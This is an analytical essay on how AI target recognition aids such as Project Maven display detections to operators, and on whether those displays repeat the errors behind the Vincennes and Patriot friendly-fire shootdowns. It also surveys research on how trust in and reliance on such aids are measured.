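# How targeting interfaces present machine-learning detections, and whether they repeat the errors of air-defense displays

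## Machine-learning detections and three errors from air-defense displays

A target recognition aid is software that detects and classifies possible military objects in sensor data and shows the result to an operator. The data may come from drone video, satellite images, radar or infrared cameras. The operator may be an intelligence analyst, a soldier or a targeting officer. Older aids used rules and templates that engineers wrote by hand. Most newer ones use machine learning, in which a program adjusts its own settings until its output matches a large set of examples that people have labelled.

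The US military first sent a system of this kind into combat in December 2017. Project Maven, a Defense Department team started that April, gave units in the Middle East an algorithm that picked out objects in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. A week into the trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. That figure does not distinguish between objects the algorithm missed, objects it detected that were not there, and objects it misnamed, which have quite different consequences for someone choosing targets. The team paired the algorithm with Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that works out an object's coordinates and places it on a map. The US Army intends to put similar aids into the scopes and heads-up displays of soldiers on foot, according to a 2020 article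 in the journal of DSIAC, a US defense information center.

### From an image to a box on the screen

The aid finds things with an object detector, which passes an image's grid of pixel values through a neural network. The network's early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to larger shapes such as wheels or a hull. The network then outputs candidate boxes at many positions in the image, each defined by its width, its height, and the horizontal and vertical position of its center. A single image can yield thousands of candidates, most of which contain nothing of interest.

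For every candidate the network also produces one raw number per class on a fixed list, and a formula converts these into scores between 0 and 1. A common choice is the softmax,

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

where z_k is the raw number for class k and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose that a candidate's raw numbers are 2.0 for "tank", 1.6 for "truck" and 0.1 for "background". The softmax turns them into 0.55, 0.37 and 0.08. The largest supplies both the class label, "tank", and the confidence score, 0.55 (which is not automatically the probability that the label is right). Since the list of classes is fixed and softmax scores must add up to 1, a combine harvester has to come out as one of the listed vehicles or as background. Other detectors score each class separately, and some multiply the result by a further score for whether the box contains any object at all.

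The software next discards every candidate whose score falls below a threshold that somebody has to choose, say 0.5. A lower threshold makes the aid show more of the real vehicles but also more false alarms.

Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats this with the next highest box that remains. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by two pixels, share 80 of the 120 pixels they cover, or 0.67. If the limit is 0.5, the procedure deletes the box with the lower score. The same rule can delete the box around a second vehicle parked close against the first. Some newer detectors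 learn to produce one box per object and skip this step.

In video, a tracker then links detections from one frame to the next. It uses an object's recent motion to predict where the object should appear, compares the prediction with the new detections by position and often by appearance, and pairs the best matches. The resulting series of detections, which the system treats as the same object, is called a track. An unmatched detection starts a new track with a new number, and a track ends if it goes unmatched for long enough. A truck that drives behind a building may therefore have a new number when it reappears, and two trucks that cross paths may swap numbers. The class label can also change between frames, so many trackers average the scores or take a majority over recent frames.

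The operator usually sees only the bounding box (a rectangle drawn on the image), the class label, often the confidence score and, in video, a track number. On a map, a symbol at a coordinate replaces the box. The display seldom shows the runner-up class and its score, the candidates below the threshold, the boxes that suppression deleted, the frames in which the track had a different label, or any measure of how well one frame's detection matched the next. In the example above, the operator reads "tank 0.55", or only "tank", and does not learn that "truck" scored 0.37. A patch of ground where the best candidate scored 0.49 looks the same as an empty field. Much of this information is left out deliberately, because thousands of overlapping boxes would be useless. Whether the software has also removed something the operator needed depends on the decision the operator has to make.

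### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

Decades before Maven, air-defense crews were already working from computer-generated tracks, symbols and labels, with minutes or less to decide. They still make mistakes. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* describes how a US Navy cruiser shot down an American fighter during a recent deployment against the Houthis. The older cases below did not involve machine learning, so they are not evidence of how neural networks fail, but official inquiries examined what the crews saw, or thought they saw, on their displays.

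On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later, the ship's missiles hit the Airbus, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which links radar, computers and consoles.

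A console operator first entered the aircraft as "unknown-assumed enemy", apparently under a standing procedure. The identification supervisor then saw a reply on the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft's transponder and reads the coded reply. The reply was in Mode II, which belongs to military aircraft, and the ship's intelligence linked its code to Iranian F-14 fighters. It did not come from the airliner, which on the tapes gives only a Mode III reply, the mode that civilian aircraft use, from take-off to impact. Fogarty traced the mix-up to the equipment's controls. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the zone that his IFF panel was querying stayed near Bandar Abbas instead of moving with the track. A military aircraft on the ground there could have replied,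 and the atmospheric conditions that day could have carried its signal to the ship.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice net, and another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen display, the main picture for the captain and his senior officers. The tag did not show that it was based on a momentary reading that the central computer had never associated with this track. An officer who noticed the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. In the following minute, the ship sent one radio warning to an "Iranian F-14" on the military distress frequency and another to an "unknown aircraft" on the international distress frequency. The commanding officer of the frigate USS Sides, some 18 miles away, looked at the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

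The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the tag mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that entering the aircraft as an F-14 had formed a "positive, authoritative identification". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the crew would probably have acted the same way if the track had remained an assumed enemy. Crowe may be right about the outcome, but "assumed enemy" was also a category, and the crew had it before they had much evidence about the aircraft.

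The altitude error is harder to explain. The tapes show a continuous climb, but in the last minute the officers around the captain heard that the aircraft was descending. Several operators later recalled altitudes of 6,000 to 8,000 feet at about the moment of firing, when the system recorded 12,950 feet. The large screen could not display altitude in real time, so people had to get it from the character read-out, a small block of text on each console that also listed track number, identification, course, speed, range and a few other values. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer making the reports may have swapped the range and altitude figures, or called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. The inquiry's medical advisers added that he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected. The captain's air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front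 of him but passed the reports on without checking it.

So the people were wrong even though the computer's data were correct. Fogarty concluded that a captain relying only on the system's own data "might not have engaged". He recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen, and Crowe asked for an indication of whether a contact was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the devices that display approaching targets.

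Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474 over Link 11, a data link through which ships share tracks, but within a few minutes the number became 4131. With about two minutes left, a console operator selected 4474 for five seconds and got a different contact, 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The identification supervisor recalled a speed of 445 knots, when the airliner was doing about 380. But he also recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the distant contact was at 11,900. Fogarty found that 4131 had not stood for two separate tracks on Link 11 during the period in question, and concluded that no "track crossover" took place. Even so, the crew's number for the aircraft changed in the middle of the emergency, the old number came to refer to a different contact, and the inquiry's list of values on the read-out includes no earlier number. The captain had about three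 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army surface-to-air missile system that was used to stop ballistic missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions. Its computer sorted tracks into categories such as these by flight path and other characteristics, and this sorting twice contributed to the shooting down of an allied aircraft.

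The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the RAF board of inquiry, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and got no reply when they queried the track by IFF. They fired, and both airmen died. The board found that the computer's criteria for that symbol, which covered the many types of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, were much too broad for the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado met those criteria as it started its descent. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the aircraft's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

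*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command emphasized the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules. The British board agreed that the transponder had a fault but listed it as one of several contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, training, firing doctrine and a lack of communications equipment that left the battery with little view of the wider airspace.

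Eleven days later, on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of them for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which designated its path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was aimed at it. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's summary, which states that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The center ordered the launch of two missiles, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. The summary does not explain the misidentification. Its only comment on timing is that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

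In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol argued that two similar radars tracking one aircraft in the same operating mode can generate a false missile target. Postol called this explanation an informed guess. If it is correct, the second report that reassured the operators was not independent of the first.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war as a whole. It described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and the displays and software as a poor match for the conditions. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the computer had wrongly labelled one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would have produced about ten false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The odds that a missile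 symbol was real would then have been roughly even, and the symbol would not have shown the crew this. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists, among its remedies, software that better identifies, classifies and correlates objects in the air.

### Three errors and how to spot them

The "F-14" label and the anti-radiation missile symbol share the error of the categorical label. Each showed the people deciding a single category but not how weak its support was. The "F-14" label rested on a momentary reply, and the missile symbol rested on a very broad set of criteria. An evaluator can test a modern interface for this error by placing a well-supported detection next to a barely supported one of the same class and checking whether an operator can tell them apart on the screen where the decision is made.

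Default acceptance means that the machine's classification stands unless a person acts against it, or that agreeing takes less effort than checking. Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, as the psychologist John Hawley explains in CNAS (2017), but the crew, not the system, launched the missile at the Tornado. The classification stood by default because it was already on the screen, the crew had a minute to act, and a wider check had to go through a radio relay to a neighboring battery. Vincennes is a poor example of this error, since Aegis did not identify aircraft types and the crew itself concluded that the aircraft was an F-14. Comparing what an operator must do to accept a classification with what it takes to check or reject it shows whether an interface has this error.

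The third error, hidden history, occurs when a display shows a track's current state but not how it reached that state. The crew of the Vincennes saw a tag without its origin and a new track number without the old one. The Patriot crew saw a classification that would probably have changed if they had waited, but nothing marked it as provisional. A confidence score beside the label would not fix this, because it describes only the current estimate. The test for this error is whether an operator can find out, in the time the task allows, what a track's previous label or number was, when it changed, and which sensor or person changed it.

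The false reports of descent only partly fit this scheme. The consoles did not display the altitude history, which would have shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing. But they did show the correct altitude throughout, and the crew either misread it or did not look.

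## Trust, reliance and how experiments measure them

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong classification. A crew with one minute to decide may fire on a classification that it doubts, so the shooting alone doesn't show that the crew trusted the computer too much. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. In their account, people's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, and trust shapes what they intend to do. Whether they then do it also depends on their workload, their confidence in their own skill and the time they have.

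The field's terms for faulty reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation failed. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. An operator of a target recognition aid can make both errors in one shift, by accepting a "tank" label on a tractor and then dismissing the same label on a tank.

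Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the automation can do. They use "resolution" for how finely trust varies with differences in that capability. An operator who trusts the aid moderately on both sharp and hazy images may be well calibrated on average but has poor resolution. Calibrated reliance is a stricter standard because it requires the operator to accept the aid's output whenever it is right and reject it whenever it is wrong.

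### Matching the aid's accuracy is not enough

Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 detections and the operator must accept or reject each one. A decision is correct if the operator accepts a right detection or rejects a wrong one.

| What the operator does | Right detections accepted | Wrong detections accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 at random | 64 | 16 | 68 |
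| Accepts 75 after looking at each | 70 | 5 | 85 |

The operator who accepts 80 at random has an acceptance rate that matches the aid's reliability, but gets the worst result of the three. If the aid is right with probability p and the operator accepts at random with probability q, the expected share of correct decisions is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which here is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. This share rises with q when p is above one half, so an operator who cannot tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones would get more decisions correct by accepting everything.

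That advice depends on counting both kinds of mistake equally, which few people would do when choosing targets. Suppose that accepting a wrong detection is five times as bad as rejecting a right one. Accepting everything then gives a weighted error score of 100 and rejecting everything gives 80, so the operator who cannot tell right detections from wrong ones should reject everything. The operator who looked at each detection scores only 35.

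Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the ability to discriminate from the general inclination to accept. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, apply its vocabulary to the use of automation. Accepting a right output is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a wrong output is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. (These terms describe the operator's decisions. The aid has false alarms of its own, such as a box around an empty patch of ground.)

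If H is the share of right detections that the operator accepts and F is the share of wrong ones, the usual measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The operator with 85 correct decisions has H = 70/80 and F = 5/20, so d′ is 1.82 and c is −0.24. The negative c means a lean towards accepting. For the operator who accepts at random, H and F are both 0.8 and d′ is zero.

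With the same sensitivity, the better operator could have made about 87 correct decisions by accepting slightly more readily. If wrong acceptances were five times as bad as wrong rejections, it would be best to lean slightly towards rejecting. Ordering operators to be more careful can change their bias without making them better at telling a tank from a truck. To raise sensitivity, a display has to provide or draw attention to information that distinguishes the aid's right answers from its wrong ones.

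Acceptance rates also leave out the vehicles that the aid misses, because it draws no box around them for operators to accept or reject. Chen and colleagues cite a distinction between compliance, which is acting on an alert, and reliance in a narrower sense, which is taking no precautions when there is no alert. To measure this kind of reliance, an experiment has to include targets that the aid misses and record whether operators find them.

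### What trust questionnaires pick up

Suppose the operator with 85 correct decisions comes to trust the aid completely, perhaps after a run of easy cases, and starts accepting everything. The operator's score on a trust questionnaire would rise, but correct decisions would fall to 80 and wrong acceptances would rise from 5 to 20.

Trust can also change while reliance stays much the same. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped bring their confidence into line with the system's reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues also found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, and note that researchers confuse it with appropriate reliance.

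Military researchers have had trouble measuring even the attitude of trust. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 US Army drone operators in a flight simulator for an hour with an aid that alerted them to armored personnel carriers. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of them and 70 percent for the rest. Two established trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, but two single questions did. Operators with the more accurate aid agreed more that it analyzed problems consistently, and that when uncertain they believed it rather than themselves.

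This is weak evidence against the questionnaires, because the pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting the planned 34 operators. But an evaluator relying on the questionnaire totals alone would have missed a large difference in the quality of the aid. Wilson and colleagues also warn against making higher trust the ultimate goal, since it can lead to misuse.

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, tried to write a better questionnaire for the Pentagon's center for measuring calibrated trust. Their program collected data from 114 soldiers in exercises, simulations and live-fire events. They used factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer in similar ways, on part of the data. One of the four groups contained positive questions about trust, but the answers ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. They concluded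 that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", partly because some of its questions were confusing.

### Measures that use the operator's own judgment

Recording acceptances and rejections avoids these problems but creates another. An operator who accepts the label "tank" may have followed the aid, or may have thought it was a tank anyway. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first. Their reliance level is the probability that the final decision follows the AI in those cases:

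γ = Pr[a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H]

Here a is the final decision, y_AI the AI's recommendation and y_H the person's own earlier judgment.

They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose an operator labels 100 vehicles as tanks or trucks, sees the aid's labels, and makes a final choice for each. The operator and the aid agree on 60 vehicles and are right about 50 of them. Of the 40 disagreements, 20 concern vehicles in the open, where the aid is right 18 times. The other 20 concern vehicles partly hidden by trees, where the aid is right 8 times. The aid alone would score 76 and the operator alone 64. The ideal decision-maker uses the aid's labels for vehicles in the open and the operator's labels for those partly hidden, and scores 80.

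The real operator follows the aid in 30 disagreements, picking 15 at random in the open and 15 at random under the trees, and can expect to score 73. The best possible score for someone who follows the aid 30 times is 78. Of the seven correct decisions lost, two come from following the aid too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other five come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. (They divide both losses by the gap between the ideal score and the better of the two working alone, here 80 − 76 = 4, to put them on a common scale.)

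This operator relies on the aid more than the ideal decision-maker does, yet would have done better by following it every time. Guo and colleagues point to the same puzzle in published experiments. People working with an AI score below the AI alone, which suggests they rely on it too little, but most of the points they lose come from accepting its wrong advice.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, telling participants the AI's accuracy resulted in less discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its answer, and similar reliance loss. Neither task resembles identifying vehicles. The ideal score is also hard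 to estimate when every case is different, although Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a simpler pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's correct answer. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. The operator in the example would score 75 percent and 25 percent, the same as someone who followed the aid at random in three-quarters of the disagreements. Like the reliance level, these measures require people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, and that step may change how they use the advice.

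### Do people working with AI do better than either alone?

The operator in the example did better with the aid than without it, but worse than the aid alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found the same pattern on average across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The average effect of combining people with AI was 0.64 compared with people alone, and −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) compared with either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

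The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same interface for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On bird photographs, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

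The relevant comparison for a target recognition aid depends on whether the aid could ever act alone. If law or policy requires a person to decide, the practical benefit is how much better people perform with the aid than without it. Their shortfall against the AI alone is a sign that they are wasting some of its accuracy. The averages are a poor basis for predicting how any particular aid will perform, because the experiments varied widely and their participants included crowdworkers, students and doctors.

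Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, replied that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions where participants found out the correct answers. With this feedback, the human and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 below, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI also gave explanations, they scored 0.30 above with feedback and 0.31 below without it.

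No experiment in the set varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. If Berger and colleagues are right, this is a problem for targeting, where operators may learn late or never whether a detection was correct. Training operators on images with known answers could supply some of the missing feedback.

The original team has since published an automated update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents found and screened the papers and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The update covers only generative AI and excludes simple classifiers, so it provides little direct evidence about object detectors. The researchers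 also checked the agents' work on only 30 papers per stage. Still, the same pattern appeared in experiments that used newer systems and barely overlapped with the original set.

### When the aid itself is poor

Calibrating trust may seem like the wrong aim if the aid is bad, because more of the accepted detections will be wrong even when the operator's judgment is just as good. The operator who accepted 70 of 80 right detections and 5 of 20 wrong ones had one wrong detection in every fifteen accepted. With an aid that is right on only 40 of 100 detections, the same operator, with the same sensitivity and bias, would accept 35 right detections and 15 wrong ones, so three in ten of the accepted detections would be wrong.

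Chen and colleagues answer part of this objection with their situation-awareness-based transparency model, which sets out three levels of information an interface should give its operator. The first level covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. For a target recognition aid, these might be the detection and its label, the evidence for the label, and how likely the label is to be wrong. The fit is loose because Chen and colleagues designed the model for systems that plan and act, such as robots. They do not insist that an interface show all three levels, since more information means more work for the operator, and an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

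They do not expect this transparency to raise trust. Showing more about an unreliable aid should lower the operator's trust in it, and they call rejecting its wrong outputs "proper disuse". In the example, an operator who accepted everything from the poor aid would accept 60 wrong detections instead of 15.

Calibrating operators' reliance on an aid cannot produce accuracy that neither the aid nor the operators have. In the extreme case that Guo and colleagues describe, both are uninformative and every level of reliance produces an equally bad result. Parasuraman and Riley call it "abuse" when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they note that this can promote both misuse and disuse. Fielding a poor aid and leaving operators to catch its errors fits that description. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the accuracy of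 the aid alone, and of the operators without it, before asking whether their reliance is calibrated.

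## How the Maven Smart System takes a detection to a target nomination

To measure an aid separately from its operators, an evaluator first has to establish which software is the aid. This is hard for Project Maven because people use the name for at least three kinds of software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes them.

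The detection models, called Maven ATR (for "automated target recognition"), find and label objects in drone video and satellite images. They are successors to the algorithm that the Defense Department sent to the Middle East in 2017. People see the models' output and act on it in the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir, a data-analysis company that joined the project after Google left in 2018. Maven ATR is one of the platform's many data feeds. Large language models came later, and users reach them through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform.

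The distinction helps trace errors. If the screen shows a tractor as a tank, the detection model made the mistake. If it shows "tank" without the score of 0.55, somebody designed or configured the platform that way. A language model could also wrongly summarize a list of correct detections.

From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the detection models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licenses. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* reports that the project became a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget, in November 2023. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would also become one. The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* reported that he expected the change to take effect by the end of September.

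In May 2024, C4ISRNET's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) described a five-year, $480 million contract to extend the Maven Smart System from a limited number of operators to thousands at five of the military's combatant commands. Every combatant command now uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS estimates that it has about 80,000 users, based on a reported 20,000 in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

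### From the map to the strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest public demonstration of the interface at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* has a transcript and a summary of what appeared on screen. A demonstration at a vendor's conference presumably shows the workflow at its smoothest, and military units may set up their own screens differently.

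The operator starts with a map and can switch its data feeds on and off. Such a map can combine data such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version had 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, which CSIS cites. Stanley's demonstration included satellite imagery, a flight-tracking system and other feeds, as Awesome Capital (2026) describes.

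The platform draws a yellow box around each object that a detection model finds. Blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to Wikipedia. CSIS calls the objects in yellow boxes "potential targets", which is more than an object detector can establish. A detector can recognize a truck, but determining whether it belongs to an enemy unit usually requires information outside the image. If operators read yellow as "potential target", the color is a categorical label. The box would look the same around a truck with a confidence score of 0.95 as around one with a score of 0.55, unless something else on the screen distinguished them.

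Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels, and CSIS writes that the platform makes this "quick and straightforward". CSIS does not explain what validation involves. It might mean opening the original video and comparing the vehicle with reference images, or clicking a button next to the label. Stanley went from detection to nomination without mentioning a separate validation step, so it is unclear whether one always comes first or whether nominating a detection counts as validating it.

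Nominating a detection takes three clicks, which Stanley described as "left click, right click, left click". The detection then moves to a target board, whose columns Flecto summarizes as "deliberate", "dynamic", "in execution" and "complete". Planners prepare deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic targets come up during operations. Stanley said that each column has its own decision process, so the three clicks pass the detection to other people for further work and do not order a strike.

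The people who decide on a nomination may do so from its entry on the board, without going back to the image. So it matters whether the score and original image stay attached to the nomination, as well as whether the first operator looked at them. On the Vincennes, the "F-14" tag reached the captain's screen without the momentary IFF reply that had prompted it.

A recommendation algorithm then ranks the available aircraft and other weapons for the strike, and the operator can choose what it optimizes, such as time to target, fuel or munitions. The top match in the demonstration was "STRYKER1", four minutes and 23 seconds from the target. The operator selects an option, orders the strike and follows the result on surveillance feeds.

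The operator can compare several weapons and see why one ranks above another. The published accounts don't describe a similar ranked list of what the object in a detection box might be, such as "tank" with "truck" just below it.

The last step is a damage assessment, which in the demonstration reported the target more than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage. The assessment measures the weapon's effect, so a tractor that the model had labelled a tank would also be recorded as destroyed. It therefore won't provide the feedback that Berger and colleagues consider important unless someone then establishes what the object was.

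### Language models on top of the detections

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, the Smart System received detections from an outside AI system, and users could ask about them in ordinary language.

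This puts another layer between the operator and the image. An answer such as "six tanks near the bridge" could come from six detections scored 0.95 or six scored 0.55. If the detections came from different companies' models, even equal scores might not mean equal accuracy. CSIS does not describe how much information about scores and models the answers include.

Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions until at least early 2026. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court, and CSIS considers it unclear whose model will replace Claude. A replacement would not change which vehicles get a yellow box, because the detection models are separate.

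### What the operator may or may not see

Neither CSIS nor Flecto mentions a confidence score on the screen, a second-choice class, or a record of how a label has changed. The platform could still have these features, either a click away or in views that the Pentagon hasn't shown. The public record does not establish whether an operator sees any of the three by default.

Palantir's developer documentation may indicate how Maven stores detections. *Overhead CV Detection* defines a standard format for storing a detection from overhead imagery. Its optional fields include the detection's boundary, its class, the model that produced it and a "confidence label", one value of which is HIGH. The class and the confidence label are both text.

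If a display took its confidence from that last field alone, an operator could not tell a score of 0.81 from one of 0.99, assuming both counted as HIGH. The confidence display would then repeat the error of the categorical label. But this is a general format for Palantir's defense software, and another field may contain a numerical score, so the format is not evidence of what Maven's operators see.

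The public record contains only half of the information needed to apply the test for default acceptance. An operator can move a detection into the targeting workflow in three clicks, but Stanley did not demonstrate how an operator would find evidence against a label or what happens to a detection after someone rejects it.

### How accurate the detections are

Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and mostly old. The figure of about 80 percent comes from the first week of combat trials in 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) reports that Manson's book gives much lower figures for the first generation of models, below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions and at times below 10 percent. Both accounts could be right, because detectors tend to do worse on scenes unlike their training images. An accuracy figure from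 one place may therefore not apply to another.

The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. Members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested Maven extensively, correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with closer to 60 percent for Maven.

This comparison is useful, but it leaves out how often the people and the model called something else a tank. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ for either. It also doesn't show how well people do with Maven's help. Suppose the percentages are shares of tanks found and the imagery contains 100 tanks. If Maven finds only tanks that the people would have found anyway, the two together find 84. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 6.4 percent of the tanks (0.40 × 0.16), and together they find about 94. But operators who look only where Maven has drawn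 a box find at most 60. Maven could therefore add about ten tanks or lose 24, depending on what operators do outside the boxes.

The 60 percent figure is more than two years old, and the current models may be much better. CSIS writes that the system's performance has "improved dramatically" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but neither CSIS nor Stanley's presentation gives a newer accuracy figure.

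Even a perfect detector would not establish whether an object is a legitimate target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Manson's book revealed Maven's role in the raid. While most US surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

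The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Even if his account is true, the detector correctly identified a vehicle on the road, and the detection would count as a success in its accuracy figures.

### Speed, staffing and the case for the system

Most of the figures that officials and Palantir have publicized concern speed and scale. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that the 18th Airborne Corps, in its Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, could match the performance of the US military's time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The Corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had drawn on more than 2,000.

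That is a hundredfold reduction, but it compares an exercise with a war. The quoted passage doesn't define "performance" or report what share of either cell's targets were correct. The 20 people also benefited from work done elsewhere, including building and training the detection models.

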